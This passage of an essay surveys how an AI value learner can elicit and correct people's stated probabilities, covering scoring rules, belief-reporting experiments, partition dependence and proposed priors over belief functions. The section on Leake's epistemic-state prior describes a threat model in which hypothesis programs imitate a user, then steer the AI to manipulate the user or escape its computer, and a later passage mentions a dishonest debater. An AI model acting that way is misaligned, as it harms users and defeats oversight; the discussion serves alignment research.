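10 × [π(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − π)(1 − q²)] = 10 × [1 − π(1 − π) − (q − π)²].

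Only the last term depends on what she says. It is a squared distance with a minus sign in front, so it is largest, at zero, when q = π. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the expected payment, therefore does best by stating her credence. This is how the payments work out when her credence is 0.8:

| Stated probability of rain | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Expected payment |
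|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $10.00 | $0.00 | $8.00 |
| 0.9 | $9.90 | $1.90 | $8.30 |
| 0.8 | $9.60 | $3.60 | $8.40 |
| 0.7 | $9.10 | $5.10 | $8.30 |
| 0.6 | $8.40 | $6.40 | $8.00 |
| 0.5 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |

Stating 0.7 instead of 0.8 gets her $1.50 more if it stays dry and 50 cents less if it rains, which costs her 10 cents on average. Someone who dislikes risk may well accept that trade.

To see how far risk aversion moves the answer, let v be her utility for money and v′ the value to her of one more dollar. She raises q until the gain if it rains just balances the loss if it doesn't, which happens when

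q/(1 − q) = π/(1 − π) × v′(her money if it rains)/v′(her money if it stays dry).

An extra dollar is always worth the same to a risk-neutral person, so the last factor is 1 and q = π. Suppose instead that someone values money by its square root, so that $4 is only twice as good as $1, and that she has no money besides this payment. She then does best by stating about 0.74 when her credence is 0.8 and about 0.83 when it is 0.9, so risk aversion moves her answer towards 0.5 in both cases.

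A stake in the event can push the answer in either direction. Suppose a farmer with the same square-root utility has a credence of 0.5 in rain and will earn $30 from his hay if it stays dry, but nothing if it rains. His best answer is 2/3, which leaves him with $8.89 if it rains and $35.56 if it doesn't. He has four times as much money if it stays dry, so an extra dollar is worth twice as much to him if it rains. He overstates the chance of rain to insure himself against losing the hay income, and an AI that treated 2/3 as his credence would overestimate how likely he thinks rain is. A risk-neutral farmer would state 0.5 however much hay he had.

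The binarized scoring rule was designed to remove the effect of risk aversion. It uses the same formula, but the score is the chance of winning a fixed prize. Stating 0.8 gives a 96% chance of the prize if it rains and a 36% chance if it doesn't. Because there is only one prize, anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning it should state their credence, whether or not they dislike risk.

This doesn't help with the hay, though. If the prize is $10, winning it raises the square root of the farmer's money from 0 to 3.16 when it rains, but only from 5.48 to 6.32 when it stays dry. The prize is worth 3.7 times as much to him in the rain, so his best answer is now 0.79, even further from his credence than under the ordinary quadratic rule. The same calculation applies if he is choosing between a rain ticket and a lottery. All of these methods work best when the person has little stake in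 the event, but a value learner mostly needs to learn people's beliefs about events that are important to them.

### When people can see the payments

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized rule in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* with a question whose answer they had already given participants. They told students the chance that a computer would pick a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and then asked how likely it was that the computer had picked the red one. In that example, a participant who understood this and wanted the best chance of the $8 prize should have said 80%.

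One group of about 60 students could see their chances of winning for any answer they considered, and they gave a false answer 41.5% of the time. Another group of 60 was told only that accurate answers would give them the best chance of winning, and they gave a false answer 21.7% of the time. The gap was wider for probabilities other than 50%, at 52.8% against 20.3%. Only the first group's answers were skewed towards 50%.

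The payment table may explain the misreports, because stating 50% gives a 75% chance of winning whatever happens. Several students said afterwards that they had noticed this. A misreport of ten percentage points also lowers the overall chance of winning by only one point. More risk-averse students were no more likely to misreport, so the problem was not risk aversion, which the binarized rule was designed to address. When Danz and colleagues gave another group a calculator that showed the overall chance of winning for each answer, false answers fell only to 32.5%. Some of the remaining distortion may come from hedging, in which students give up a little if the likely outcome occurs to gain more if the unlikely one does.

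Such distortions can change what an observer concludes about people's values. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment in which men chose more often than women to be paid by tournament instead of by the number of problems they solved. When participants didn't see the details of the payments for reporting their beliefs, the men's reports were more overconfident than the women's, and this helped explain why more men entered the tournament. When participants did see the details, the difference in confidence disappeared from the reports and no longer helped explain the choices. An AI that relied on this second set of reports would be more likely to conclude that men entered more often because they like competing more.

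The obvious remedy is to pay people by a good rule and show the payment numbers only to those who ask. Of the 60 students who didn't see the payments, only one asked. But this remedy may become less effective over many rounds. In another group, students learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned, and false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. A user who regularly received such payments from an AI would presumably learn the pattern too.

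Both main groups in this experiment earned money in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show whether paying people is better than not paying them. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) compared the binarized rule and a BDM lottery with simply asking. Both paid methods took more time and effort than simply asking and led to larger errors, especially the binarized rule. People who were good at probabilistic reasoning made smaller errors under BDM, but did no better than others under the binarized rule. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review experimental tests and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

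Payment did better in some earlier experiments. One compared five paid methods with a plain question in a two-player game. The paid answers were no better at predicting what the other player would do, but they were better at predicting what the participants themselves did. Predicting people's own actions may be the more important test for a value learner, but most of the recent studies report accuracy about urns, which is easier to measure. I expect a plain question to be good enough for most everyday purposes, and payment to be more useful where people have little reason to think before they answer.

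### Answers that change with the grouping

Hiding the payments leaves another distortion in place. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, followed that advice in a Swiss laboratory and asked participants how likely they were to rank first in a group of four. Those asked for the chance of ranking first or not first gave first place 37.7% on average, while those asked for the chance of each of the four ranks gave it 21.6%. In both groups, only the figure for first place affected payment. Since the average chance of ranking first is 25%, a researcher would call these people overconfident based on the first set of answers but not the second.

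Zihlmann explains the gap by supposing that people mix their credence with a default, d, which divides the probability evenly among the options in front of them:

q = (1 − α)π + αd.

The default for first place is 1/2 with two options and 1/4 with four. Since he assigned people to the two questions at random, both groups should have the same average credence, and any difference in their answers should come from the default. The answers differ by 0.161 and the defaults by 0.25, so α is 0.161/0.25 = 0.64. Solving for the average credence from either question's answers gives about 0.155, which would make the participants underconfident. When he asked them to name their most likely rank, 15.8% said first. This match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the share of people who name first place doesn't have to equal their average credence in it.

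The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In a betting game for the 2022 World Cup, 415 people gave probabilities for four football matches. For Serbia against Switzerland, "Serbia wins or draw" received 40% on average as a single option. When the betting slip listed a Serbian win and a draw separately, the two together received 53%. The weight on the default varies between tasks, however. It was 0.26 in a task with urns, well under half its value for the rankings.

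Correcting an individual's answer in this way is risky. With α = 0.64 and two options, the formula turns any answer below 32% into a negative credence, so an answer of 10% becomes −0.61. Zihlmann acknowledges that the average weight won't fit everyone and that the straight-line formula may fail near 0 and 1. The correction is meant for the average of a group, but a value learner usually wants to know about one person.

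Psychologists call this sensitivity to grouping partition dependence. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, models it in a way that keeps every corrected answer between 0 and 1. In his model, people want their answers to be close to what they believe, but they also want to remain noncommittal, which pulls the answers towards an even split. If the options are E₁, E₂ and so on, the stated probability of option i is

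q(Eᵢ) = π(Eᵢ)^λ / Σⱼ π(Eⱼ)^λ,

where the sum covers all the options in the question. When λ is 1, people state their credences exactly. When it is 0, they give every option the same probability.

Suppose Ann's credences are 0.6 for rain, 0.3 for a cloudy but dry day and 0.1 for sunshine, and that her λ is 0.69. If we ask about rain or no rain, her answer for rain is 0.6^0.69/(0.6^0.69 + 0.4^0.69) = 0.57. If we list all three kinds of weather, the denominator becomes 0.6^0.69 + 0.3^0.69 + 0.1^0.69, and her answer falls to 0.52, even though her credence in rain is still 0.6.

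With two options, the log-odds of the answer under the formula are λ times the log-odds of the credence, so we divide by λ to recover the log-odds of the credence. Ann's answer of 0.57 has log-odds of 0.28. Dividing by λ = 0.69 gives 0.41, which corresponds to a credence of 0.6.

The AI can infer λ from answers to several yes-or-no questions. If we ask Ann separately about rain, cloud without rain, and sunshine, she will say 57%, 36% and 18%, which add up to 111%. Exactly one of the three must happen, so her credences should add up to 100%, and 0.69 is the value of λ that makes the corrected answers do so. Dividing each answer by 1.11 would also bring the total to 100%, but it would give 51% for rain instead of 60%.

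Suleymanov got the value 0.69 by fitting data from Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, who asked 308 Berkeley students about the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin, grouping the possible results in several ways. For 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh, the best overall value was 0.23, so their answers were much closer to an even split. Even among the students, no single value fit every grouping. When the options were "0 to 4 heads", "5 heads" and "6 to 10 heads", the best λ was 0.05. For a grouping into five options it was 2.17, meaning that the students exaggerated the differences. Suleymanov therefore lets λ vary with the grouping, which fits the data much better but means that a correction learned from one set of questions may be wrong for another.

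Both models assume that the person has a stable credence and that the question distorts only the report. If people construct their credences when asked, the grouping may change the credence itself. Grouping can also affect choices. Suleymanov recounts an experiment in which many people would pay more for insurance covering hospitalisation for any disease or accident than for insurance covering it for any reason, even though the second policy includes the first. To explain why someone bought the first policy, an AI should ask for their probabilities of disease and accident in the same terms as the policy. A credence corrected for the grouping would explain the purchase less well, because the grouping helped persuade the buyer.

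### Exposing a misreport

The easiest check is to ask the same question again later, which can help tell Carl and Dina apart if their credences haven't changed. Dina's errors have a variance of 2 in log-odds, so if she has forgotten her first answer, her two answers will typically differ by about 2 in log-odds, as 0.5 and 0.88 do. Carl makes no such errors, so he will repeat his answer. But a forecaster who announces 0.6 every day, whatever she thinks, will also repeat hers, and someone whose answer has changed may have learned something in the meantime.

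We can also ask for the complement, the probability that it won't rain. This exposes people who tend to agree with whatever statement they see. An official in the NATO survey who rated both a statement and its negation 70% likely would have shown this tendency. Asking for the complement won't expose a pull towards 50%, though. If Ann's credence is 0.8 and she says "70%" for rain and "30%" for no rain, her answers still add up to 100%. In both Zihlmann's model and Suleymanov's, answers to a yes-or-no question and its complement always add up to 100%, however strong the pull.

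To expose that pull, we have to regroup the outcomes. If Ann gives rain 57% when the alternative is "no rain" and 52% when the alternatives are "cloudy but dry" and "sunny", her answers can't both match a single credence in rain. She may notice the regrouping and adjust her second answer to match her first, so it is better to ask the two questions at different times or put other questions between them.

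Changing the stake can reveal hedging. If the farmer says 2/3 while his hay is in the field and 0.5 after selling it in advance at a fixed price, his first answer may have been insurance. It may also have been sincere, since people with a lot to lose can come to expect the worst. Asking him without payment while the hay is still in the field helps distinguish the two, because an unpaid answer can't serve as insurance. He could still have a reason to distort his answer if he knows that an AI will act on it.

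Another check compares what people say with what they do. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, start from the idea that a report of someone's belief should include everything they know about the event and use in making their choice. If it does, then among occasions when the person states the same probability, their choice should not help us predict the event. If the choice does help, the person knows more than they reported.

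The forecaster who always announces 0.6 fails this test. If her u is 0.4 and her credence in rain is 0.9 on cloudy days and 0.3 on clear days, she takes her umbrella on cloudy days and leaves it on clear days. Her announcement is the same every day, but it rains on 90% of the days when she takes the umbrella and on 30% of the days when she doesn't.

The test doesn't require us to know her utilities, which is very useful when we are trying to learn them, but it does require that they stay the same from day to day. If she also took an umbrella on cloudy days because she likes how it looks against a grey sky, her choices would predict rain without revealing any hidden belief. Another limitation is that someone who states random probabilities and chooses at random will pass. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second test, which checks whether, as an event's stated probability rises, choices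 shift consistently towards the options that are better if it happens.

They applied the tests to language models making medical diagnoses. The models' decisions contained information about the patients that their stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Each model gave its probability and its decision in separate conversations, so neither could influence the other. People remember what they were asked, and having said "60%" may change what they do next. Howe and colleagues found that drawing a histogram before seeing any chips made little difference to the histograms people drew afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring, but their participants were only reporting beliefs and had no decision to make.

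## Turning stated probabilities into constraints on a person's beliefs

Ann will answer only a limited number of questions, and her choices often depend on beliefs that nobody has asked her about. To account for those beliefs, an AI needs a belief function, which assigns a credence to every proposition in some set, including those Ann has never discussed. Each of her answers becomes a constraint on this function, such as "the credence in rain is 0.7". Even if she states her credences exactly, her answers usually fit many belief functions, and the AI's conclusions about her values can depend on which one it picks.

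### Filling in what Ann didn't say

Suppose Ann is planning a two-day hike that she will enjoy unless it rains on both days. She says "0.6" for rain on Saturday and "0.6" for Sunday, then decides to stay at home. Set the utility of a hike with two wet days to 0 and the utility of an enjoyable one to 1, and let u be the utility of staying at home. Her choice shows that u is more than 1 − π, where π is her credence that it will rain on both days, a number we never asked her for.

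If her credences are coherent, her two answers limit what π can be. Her credence in rain on Saturday only is 0.6 − π, and so is her credence in rain on Sunday only. That leaves 1 − π − 2(0.6 − π) = π − 0.2 for a dry weekend. None of these credences can be negative, so π is between 0.2 and 0.6. If π is 0.2, u is above 0.8, and if π is 0.6, u is above 0.4. Since we don't know π, we can only be sure that u is above 0.4.

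Armstrong calls an incomplete set of probabilities like Ann's a partial probability distribution, as long as at least one complete distribution agrees with it. A further probability follows logically if it has the same value in every complete distribution that agrees with the set. For example, if Ann had also said "0.5" for rain on both days, her credence in rain on Saturday only would have to be 0.1. Usually the set only limits a further probability to a range, which has no gaps because any mixture of two complete distributions that agree with the set also agrees with it.

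The same method works for any number of propositions. Each combination of true and false is called a possible world and has an unknown probability. These probabilities must be at least 0 and add up to 1. The probabilities of the worlds in which it rains on Saturday must add up to 0.6, and each of the person's other answers adds a similar condition. A computer can then find the lowest and highest probabilities that these conditions allow for another proposition. This is called a linear program because each condition limits a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities.

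The number of worlds doubles with each new proposition. Ten propositions have 1,024 worlds, and thirty have over a billion. Some methods avoid listing them all, but none is known to be fast in every case. If someone gave a probability of 1 to every condition on a long list, checking those answers for coherence would require determining whether all the conditions can be true at once, which is a well-known hard problem in computer science.

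Bounds are safe but often too wide to be useful. The maximum entropy rule picks the single belief function within them that has the highest entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p log p, summed over the possible worlds, and it is highest when the probabilities are as even as the constraints allow. For Ann's weekend, the rule treats the two days as independent and gives π = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. An AI that relied on this would conclude that u is above 0.64. But wet days tend to come together, and if Ann knows this, her π may be 0.5, in which case her choice shows only that u is above 0.5. The AI would then have overestimated how much her choice revealed, because it relied on a precise number for something Ann hadn't told it.

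Maximum entropy also depends on how we list the possibilities. If all we know is that Serbia will play Switzerland, it gives a Serbian win a probability of 1/2 when the alternative is "no Serbian win" and 1/3 when the alternatives are a draw and a Swiss win. The same even split pulled people's answers about the World Cup away from their credences. An AI that filled in beliefs this way would add a similar distortion.

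The third option is a prior over belief functions. The AI starts with a probability for each belief function that Ann might have, discards those that don't fit her answers, and rescales the rest. If it starts by treating all coherent belief functions over the four possible weekends as equally likely, then after her two answers π is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, with an average of 0.4. Unlike maximum entropy, this method records how unsure the AI is. It also lets the AI use what it knows about people. If most people think wet days come together, the prior can give more weight to higher values of π. But someone has to choose the prior, and with so few answers from Ann it will have a large effect.

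### Beliefs about mathematics

All three methods, as described so far, assume that Ann is coherent. This means that she gives a credence of 1 to every logical and mathematical truth, because these are true in every possible world, and the same credence to any two logically equivalent statements. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. No one is logically omniscient, and an AI that assumes people are can misread their choices.

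Suppose Ben wants to pay as little as possible for a loan. One lender asks for $100 a month for 36 months and another $150 a month for 22 months. Ben says the first loan has a 0.8 probability of costing less overall, and takes it. In fact it costs $3,600 and the other $3,300. There is no possible world in which 3,600 is less than 3,300, so no coherent belief function fits his answer and the linear program has no solution. If the AI sets his answer aside and assumes that he did the arithmetic correctly, it will conclude that he was willing to pay an extra $300 for lower monthly payments. It may then look for more loans like this one for him.

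The same problem arises with Amy, who rang her neighbour to find out whether her parcel had arrived because she couldn't do the mathematics that would have told her. An AI that assumed she was logically omniscient would conclude that she already knew, and might infer that she rang because she wanted a chat.

We can account for Ben's 0.8 by including impossible worlds in the calculation, such as one where the first loan is cheaper. However, if we include every combination of true and false sentences, we can no longer infer anything from his answers about the beliefs we didn't ask about. For example, he could be sure that it will rain on Saturday and also sure that it won't rain that weekend. We therefore need a belief function that follows the laws of probability only as far as the person plausibly does.

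### The epistemic state prior

*Epistemic states as a potential benign prior* (Leake, 2024) proposes a prior over belief functions of this kind for an AI that talks with a user. The proposed AI repeatedly predicts what the user would say after a very long period of reflection, and outputs that. To do this, it needs hypotheses about the user and a prior that weights them. The best-known general method, Solomonoff induction, treats every computer program that could have produced the observations as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight.

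Leake worries that some of those programs would imitate the user until the AI relied on them, then produce whatever predictions would make the AI manipulate the real user or break out of its computer. More conversation wouldn't rule out such a program, because the program would predict every word correctly until then. The proposed remedy is to restrict the hypotheses to ones about what the user believes. A set of beliefs that matches everything the user has said, yet is arranged to turn against the user later, would have to be stranger and more complex than a sincere person's beliefs, so Leake hopes it would get very little weight.

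The proposal's central object is a function

P_u(h, φ),

which is the credence that user u has in the statement φ after the conversation history h. The history is a list of the AI's outputs and the user's replies, and grows by one entry a second. Statements are written expressions, so two expressions can have different credences even if they are mathematically equivalent. Leake's example is that "2 + 2 = 4" and the correct answer to the P versus NP question, a famous unsolved problem in computer science, are both true in every possible world. A user can be certain of the first and have no idea about the second.

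The user supplies constraints by writing formal claims between special tags, and the AI searches the conversation for these claims. In one example from the post, the user claims that, for any piece of text, there is a 0.9 probability that they would repeat it if the AI's simulation of them were asked to. The 0.9 applies to each text separately. Being 90% sure of repeating every text would be a much stronger claim.

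A few rules then apply exactly:

- "True" has a credence of 1 and "false" has a credence of 0.
- P_u(h, φ) = 1 − P_u(h, not φ).
- The order of the parts in "φ and ψ" or "φ or ψ" makes no difference.

Leake leaves out the rule that "A and (B or C)" means the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)", because applying it is closer to making an inference, which the user may not have done.

Everything else is a matter of degree. By default, credences tend towards 1/2, and a credence tends to stay where it was a second ago. They also tend towards coherence, in that P_u(h, φ) should be close to

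P_u(h, φ and ψ) + P_u(h, φ and not ψ).

In each case, Leake uses a normal distribution, so small departures are common and large ones rare. Leake calls the mathematics "mostly pseudomath" and is unsure how to make several such tendencies "tug against each other" sensibly.

A simple way to combine the distributions is to multiply them and rescale. Suppose Ann gives 0.6 to rain with wind and 0.3 to rain without wind, and we want her credence in rain. Coherence requires 0.9, while the default is 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for departures from coherence and 0.2 for departures from the default, coherence gets four times the weight, because weights are proportional to one over the variance. The most likely value is then (4 × 0.9 + 0.5)/5 = 0.82. If the standard deviation for coherence is 0.4 instead, the most likely value falls to 0.58. The proposal doesn't specify these standard deviations,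 which could vary widely between people and subjects.

The last component is a prior on how much information the user's beliefs contain. The information in an event is −log₂ of its probability, so learning that an event with probability 1/8 happened provides three bits. If Ann's credence in some statement could equally well be any whole percentage from 0 to 100, learning that credence provides about 6.7 bits, but it provides none if her other credences already determine it. Leake would estimate how many bits the user's whole set of beliefs contains and how many bits it changes by each second, then favour belief functions near those figures. Another option is to favour belief functions with as few bits as possible.

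The way the proposal counts bits needs the most work. Learning an exact credence on a continuous scale is infinitely surprising, so the AI would have to round credences before counting bits. The definition is also circular, because the number of bits in a set of beliefs depends on how improbable the prior makes it. Deceptive beliefs therefore contain many bits only if another part of the prior already makes them improbable. Leake's argument that deception is complex is intuitive, but the proposal doesn't yet include a measure of complexity that would make it precise.

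### Comparing the moon and the sun

Leake uses three claims to illustrate how the AI would fill in a missing belief. The user assigns a probability of 0.99 to the rule that if a is smaller than b, and b is smaller than c, then a is smaller than c. The user assigns 0.95 each to the claims that the moon is smaller than the earth and that the earth is smaller than the sun. From these, the AI could infer that the user's credence that the moon is smaller than the sun is well above 0.5.

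Full coherence would give a more definite answer. If the moon is not smaller than the sun, at least one of the three claims must be false. The probabilities that they are false are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.05, so the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.11. The user's credence that the moon is smaller than the sun must therefore be at least 0.89. If we read the first claim as being only about these three bodies, the probability that the other two claims are true and the conclusion is false is exactly 0.01, so the credence can be at most 0.99.

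| Method, assuming full coherence | Rain on both days of the hike | Moon smaller than the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Average, with all coherent belief functions equally likely | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The methods give nearly the same results for the moon because the three claims leave little room for them to differ. The choice of method matters more for Ann's hike.

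Leake's prior doesn't guarantee even the lower bound of 0.89. To reach the conclusion, the user has to apply a general rule to three particular bodies, combine two facts and draw the inference. The exact rules don't cover these steps, so on their own those rules would allow any credence in the conclusion from 0 to 1. The tendency towards coherence raises the credence, and the default of 1/2 limits the increase. Without choosing the standard deviations, we can say only that the credence will probably be high.

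For a value learner, this vagueness is often appropriate. Ben may be 95% sure that the pharmacy closes at six and 95% sure that it is past six, and still walk there for his medicine because he hasn't put the two together. An AI that assumed full coherence would infer that he is at least 90% sure the pharmacy is closed, and would look for some other reason for the walk. An AI using Leake's prior could still infer that he wants his medicine.

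Ideally, the AI would know which inferences a person is likely to have made. Leake considers assigning an amount of effort to each step of reasoning. If it takes 10 units of effort to get from what the person knows to A, and another 24 to get from A to B, then B takes at most 34 units to reach, and the AI could expect the person's credence in B to reflect the reasoning less reliably than their credence in A. This would explain why people are surer of 2 + 2 = 4 than of 17 × 23 = 391. However, Leake notes that rules of inference weighted by their complexity look a lot like computer programs weighted by their length, and the proposal was meant to avoid a prior over programs.

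### When the user contradicts an earlier claim

The AI treats the user's claims as exact equalities, so even ordinary answers can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose Ann gives 0.7 to rain and 0.4 to no rain. The exact rules require her credence in no rain to be 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so no belief function can satisfy both claims. In Leake's outline of the program, a hypothesis about the user gets weight only if all the user's claims hold. Every hypothesis therefore has a weight of 0, and the AI has no basis for choosing one reply over another. Ann could give these answers without being confused, since credences of 0.65 in rain and 0.35 in no rain become 0.7 and 0.4 if she rounds both up to the nearest tenth.

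The program handles some other contradictions better, depending on which rule they break. Suppose Ann gives 0.4 to rain, 0.3 to rain with wind and 0.2 to rain without wind. The last two should add up to 0.4, but they add up to 0.5. Because the rule this breaks is only a tendency, there are still belief functions that fit all three claims.

Changing one's mind can be fatal too. In the text of the post, each claim about the moon and the sun has its own history (h₁, h₂ and h₃), so a user could give 0.7 to a statement at one time and 0.4 at another. The program works differently. It collects claims from the whole conversation and ties them all to the current history. If Ann says "0.7" for rain at the weekend, reads a new forecast and says "0.4", the program requires

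P_u(current history, rain) = 0.7 and P_u(current history, rain) = 0.4.

No function can return both values, so the AI again cannot find one that fits the user's claims. This is probably an oversight, easily fixed by tying each claim to the time the user made it. A value learner needs those times anyway to match beliefs with choices.

When a person's stated probabilities contradict each other at a single moment, the AI needs to replace the equalities with an error model instead. Suppose Ann's stated probabilities scatter around her credences with equal errors in log-odds. Her "0.7" for rain implies a credence of 0.7 in rain, and her "0.4" for no rain implies 0.6. Averaging these in log-odds gives a best estimate of 0.65, as does least squares, a standard method for reconciling conflicting claims. With an error model, the AI can continue after an inconsistent answer and give less weight to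 her claims on subjects where she often contradicts herself.

Once claims can be inaccurate, the AI also has to decide whether Ann misreported her belief or changed it. The tendency towards stability affects this decision. Suppose that credences typically change by 0.001 a second, in either direction at random. Over a day of 86,400 seconds, the changes would add up to a standard deviation of about 0.29, which seems reasonable for the weather. But if Ann reads a forecast and drops from 0.7 to 0.4 in one second, that is 300 times the typical change, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution. The AI would therefore decide that she had misstated her belief at least once. A better prior would allow occasional jumps, especially when the person has just learned something. But it might also allow the deceptive hypotheses that Leake wants to exclude, since beliefs that suddenly turn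 against the user also involve a jump.

Errors that are consistent with each other are harder to repair. A commenter on the post asks what happens if the user gets the claims wrong in some fundamental but nonobvious way, or is a poor predictor on an important subject. The risk is greater because the AI does more than infer what the user believes. It also weights each hypothesis about how the user would behave by the credence the user gives it, which is correct only if the user's credences are calibrated. An employer who sincerely denies being biased would give high credence to hypotheses in which he treats all candidates fairly. The AI would then give those hypotheses high weight, unless something in the conversation ruled them out.

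A value learner could avoid this by using the belief function only for what the employer believed when he made his decisions. It would also draw on his past behaviour to predict how he would treat future candidates. But it would then need a prior over hypotheses about his behaviour, and the proposal was meant to replace that prior.

### Learning the prior from human judgements

We could ask people what they find plausible instead of writing down rules for it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to do this called learning the prior. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version. The method is meant to get an AI to draw the conclusions from a large body of data that people would draw if they could study it all. Otherwise, an AI trained on questions that people can answer may learn to give human-like answers to harder questions,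 even when it has better information.

In Barnes's example, we want to identify dog breeds in photographs. We have one set of photographs with labels, D, and another without, D′. All the huskies in D are standing on snow, but some of those in D′ are on grass. A neural network trained on D might learn to label a photo "husky" if its bottom half contains a lot of white, which works perfectly on D but fails on photos of huskies on grass. People would find it far more plausible that "husky" refers to a kind of dog.

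Let Z be a set of written instructions, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". People make two kinds of judgement:

- Prior(Z) is how plausible the instructions are before seeing the labelled photos.
- P(y | x, Z) is how likely label y is for photo x, assuming that the instructions are true.

The AI then looks for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

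where the sum covers all the labelled photos in D. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with the human judgements as the prior and the likelihood. People can't judge every Z or every photo, so two models learn to imitate their judgements. As the search moves to new instructions, people judge some of those as well, and the models train on the new judgements. Finally, people use the winning instructions to label a sample of D′, and another model learns from their labels. Each model only has to handle more examples of the kind it trained on, so the step from snow to grass depends on human judgement.

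Suppose people give the wolf-like description a prior of 0.2 and the snow rule a prior of 0.001. If D contains 100 huskies and both give each correct label a probability of 0.9, the wolf-like description wins because its prior is 200 times as high. If the snow rule instead gives each label 0.95, perhaps because snow is easier to see than a partly hidden dog, it makes the 100 labels (0.95/0.9)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 223 times as likely, which narrowly outweighs its lower prior. Whether the AI learns the wolf-like description therefore depends on how implausible people find the snow rule, which a rough ranking doesn't specify precisely enough.

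This makes the judgements hard to collect. Barnes thinks it unreasonable to ask people to state Prior(Z) directly and suggests asking them which of two sets of instructions is more likely, then fitting a model to their choices. Comparisons are easier, but nearly everyone would choose the wolf-like description over the snow rule whether they thought it 20 times as plausible or 2,000 times, and the outcome in this example depends on which it is. We could ask for the ratio instead, though people may be no better at stating large ratios than small probabilities.

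### Judging a long text

For difficult subjects, Z might have to be as long as a library. A person may still be able to use it to label a photo of a dog by looking up only the entries on similar dogs. Judging Prior(Z) is harder, because it depends on the whole text. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) interprets Prior(Z) most directly, as the probability that every statement in Z is true. A single contradiction makes this probability 0. Even a thousand independent statements that are each 99% likely have about a 0.00004 chance of all being true.

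In practice, the statements won't be independent. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) gives an example with four statements that reword the claim that a husky resembles a wolf, and a fifth that says tomatoes are usually red. If each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four husky statements are true is also about 0.9, since if one is true, the others almost certainly are too. Adding the unrelated tomato statement lowers this to about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Someone who knew only that each of five statements had a probability of 0.9 could conclude only that their joint probability was between 0.5 and 0.9. With ten such statements, the lower bound is 0.

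Statements don't divide naturally into small groups that people could judge separately, as they might if each statement depended on only a few others. For example, a language model can turn a sentence about huskies into one about tomatoes through a series of small changes, and every sentence along the way is closely related to many others.

Judging the statements in pairs isn't enough either, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die. Consider three events: rolling 1 or 2, rolling 1 or 3, and rolling 1 or 4. Each has probability 1/2, and any two happen together with probability 1/4. All three also happen together with probability 1/4, when the die lands on 1. Now replace the third event with rolling 2 or 3. The single and paired probabilities stay the same, but the three events can no longer happen together. From those probabilities alone, we can conclude only that the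 probability of all three happening together is between 0 and 1/4. Maximum entropy would give 1/8, which is wrong in both cases.

One suggestion is to have two AI systems debate how plausible Z is, with a person as the judge. But in the second die case, a dishonest debater could cite accurate probabilities for every pair as evidence that all three events might well happen together. The method would need some assurance that the other debater could always find a short and convincing reply. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests studying which patterns of dependence make such arguments misleading, so that we know when to distrust them.

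Barnes also considers letting Z be a neural network instead of plain text, with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People would judge whether the notes make sense given how the parts are connected. If the part labelled "snow" could activate the part labelled "husky" without ears or fur, they could reject the network as implausible. An annotated network would be shorter than a pixel-by-pixel description of a husky, but it isn't clear that people could understand a large one well enough to judge it. Barnes calls the whole method more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

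The method might work better for the smaller task of filling in one person's beliefs. The data would be Ann's answers, and Z would be a short description of how she thinks, such as "she expects wet days to come together and mostly trusts the radio forecast". Other people would judge how plausible the description is and how likely such a person would be to give Ann's answers. They know that wet days tend to come together and would expect Ann to know it too, so they would probably put her credence in a completely wet weekend above the 0.36 that maximum entropy gave. They would also tend to assume she shares their opinions. If Ann believed something that most people find absurd, they would give the correct description of her a very low prior, and she would have to provide a lot of evidence before the AI accepted it.

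## Reconciling claims that contradict each other

The forecaster gives 0.4 for rain on the first day, 0.8 for rain on the second day if the first is wet, and 0.2 for rain on both. No belief function fits all three claims, because the first two imply 0.32 for rain on both days. An AI can't safely pick just one or two of the claims, because its conclusions about her values will depend on which it picks. Suppose she cancels a two-day hike that only rain on both days would spoil. As with Ann's hike, the utility of staying at home, u, must be more than 1 minus her credence in two wet days. Her direct answer of 0.2 puts u above 0.8, while the product of her other two answers only puts it above 0.68.

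### The nearest coherent set

Write a for her credence in rain on the first day and b for her credence in rain on the second day if the first is wet. Coherence then makes her credence in two wet days ab. Suppose her errors in stating these credences are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and that the AI had no strong expectations about a and b. The most likely credences are then approximately the ones that minimise the sum of the squared errors,

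(0.4 − a)² + (0.8 − b)² + (0.2 − ab)².

This is the method of least squares, which Lindley and colleagues consider the most usable way to estimate a person's underlying credences. At the minimum, small changes in a or b make no difference to the sum, so

a − 0.4 + b(ab − 0.2) = 0 and b − 0.8 + a(ab − 0.2) = 0.

The solution is a = 0.347 and b = 0.776, which gives 0.269 for two wet days, 0.069 above her stated 0.2. As a check, 0.069 times b is 0.053, the amount a has fallen below 0.4, and 0.069 times a is 0.024, the amount b has fallen below 0.8. The credence for the first day moves further because lowering a reduces the product by about 0.8 times the change in a, while lowering b reduces it by only about 0.4 times the change in b.

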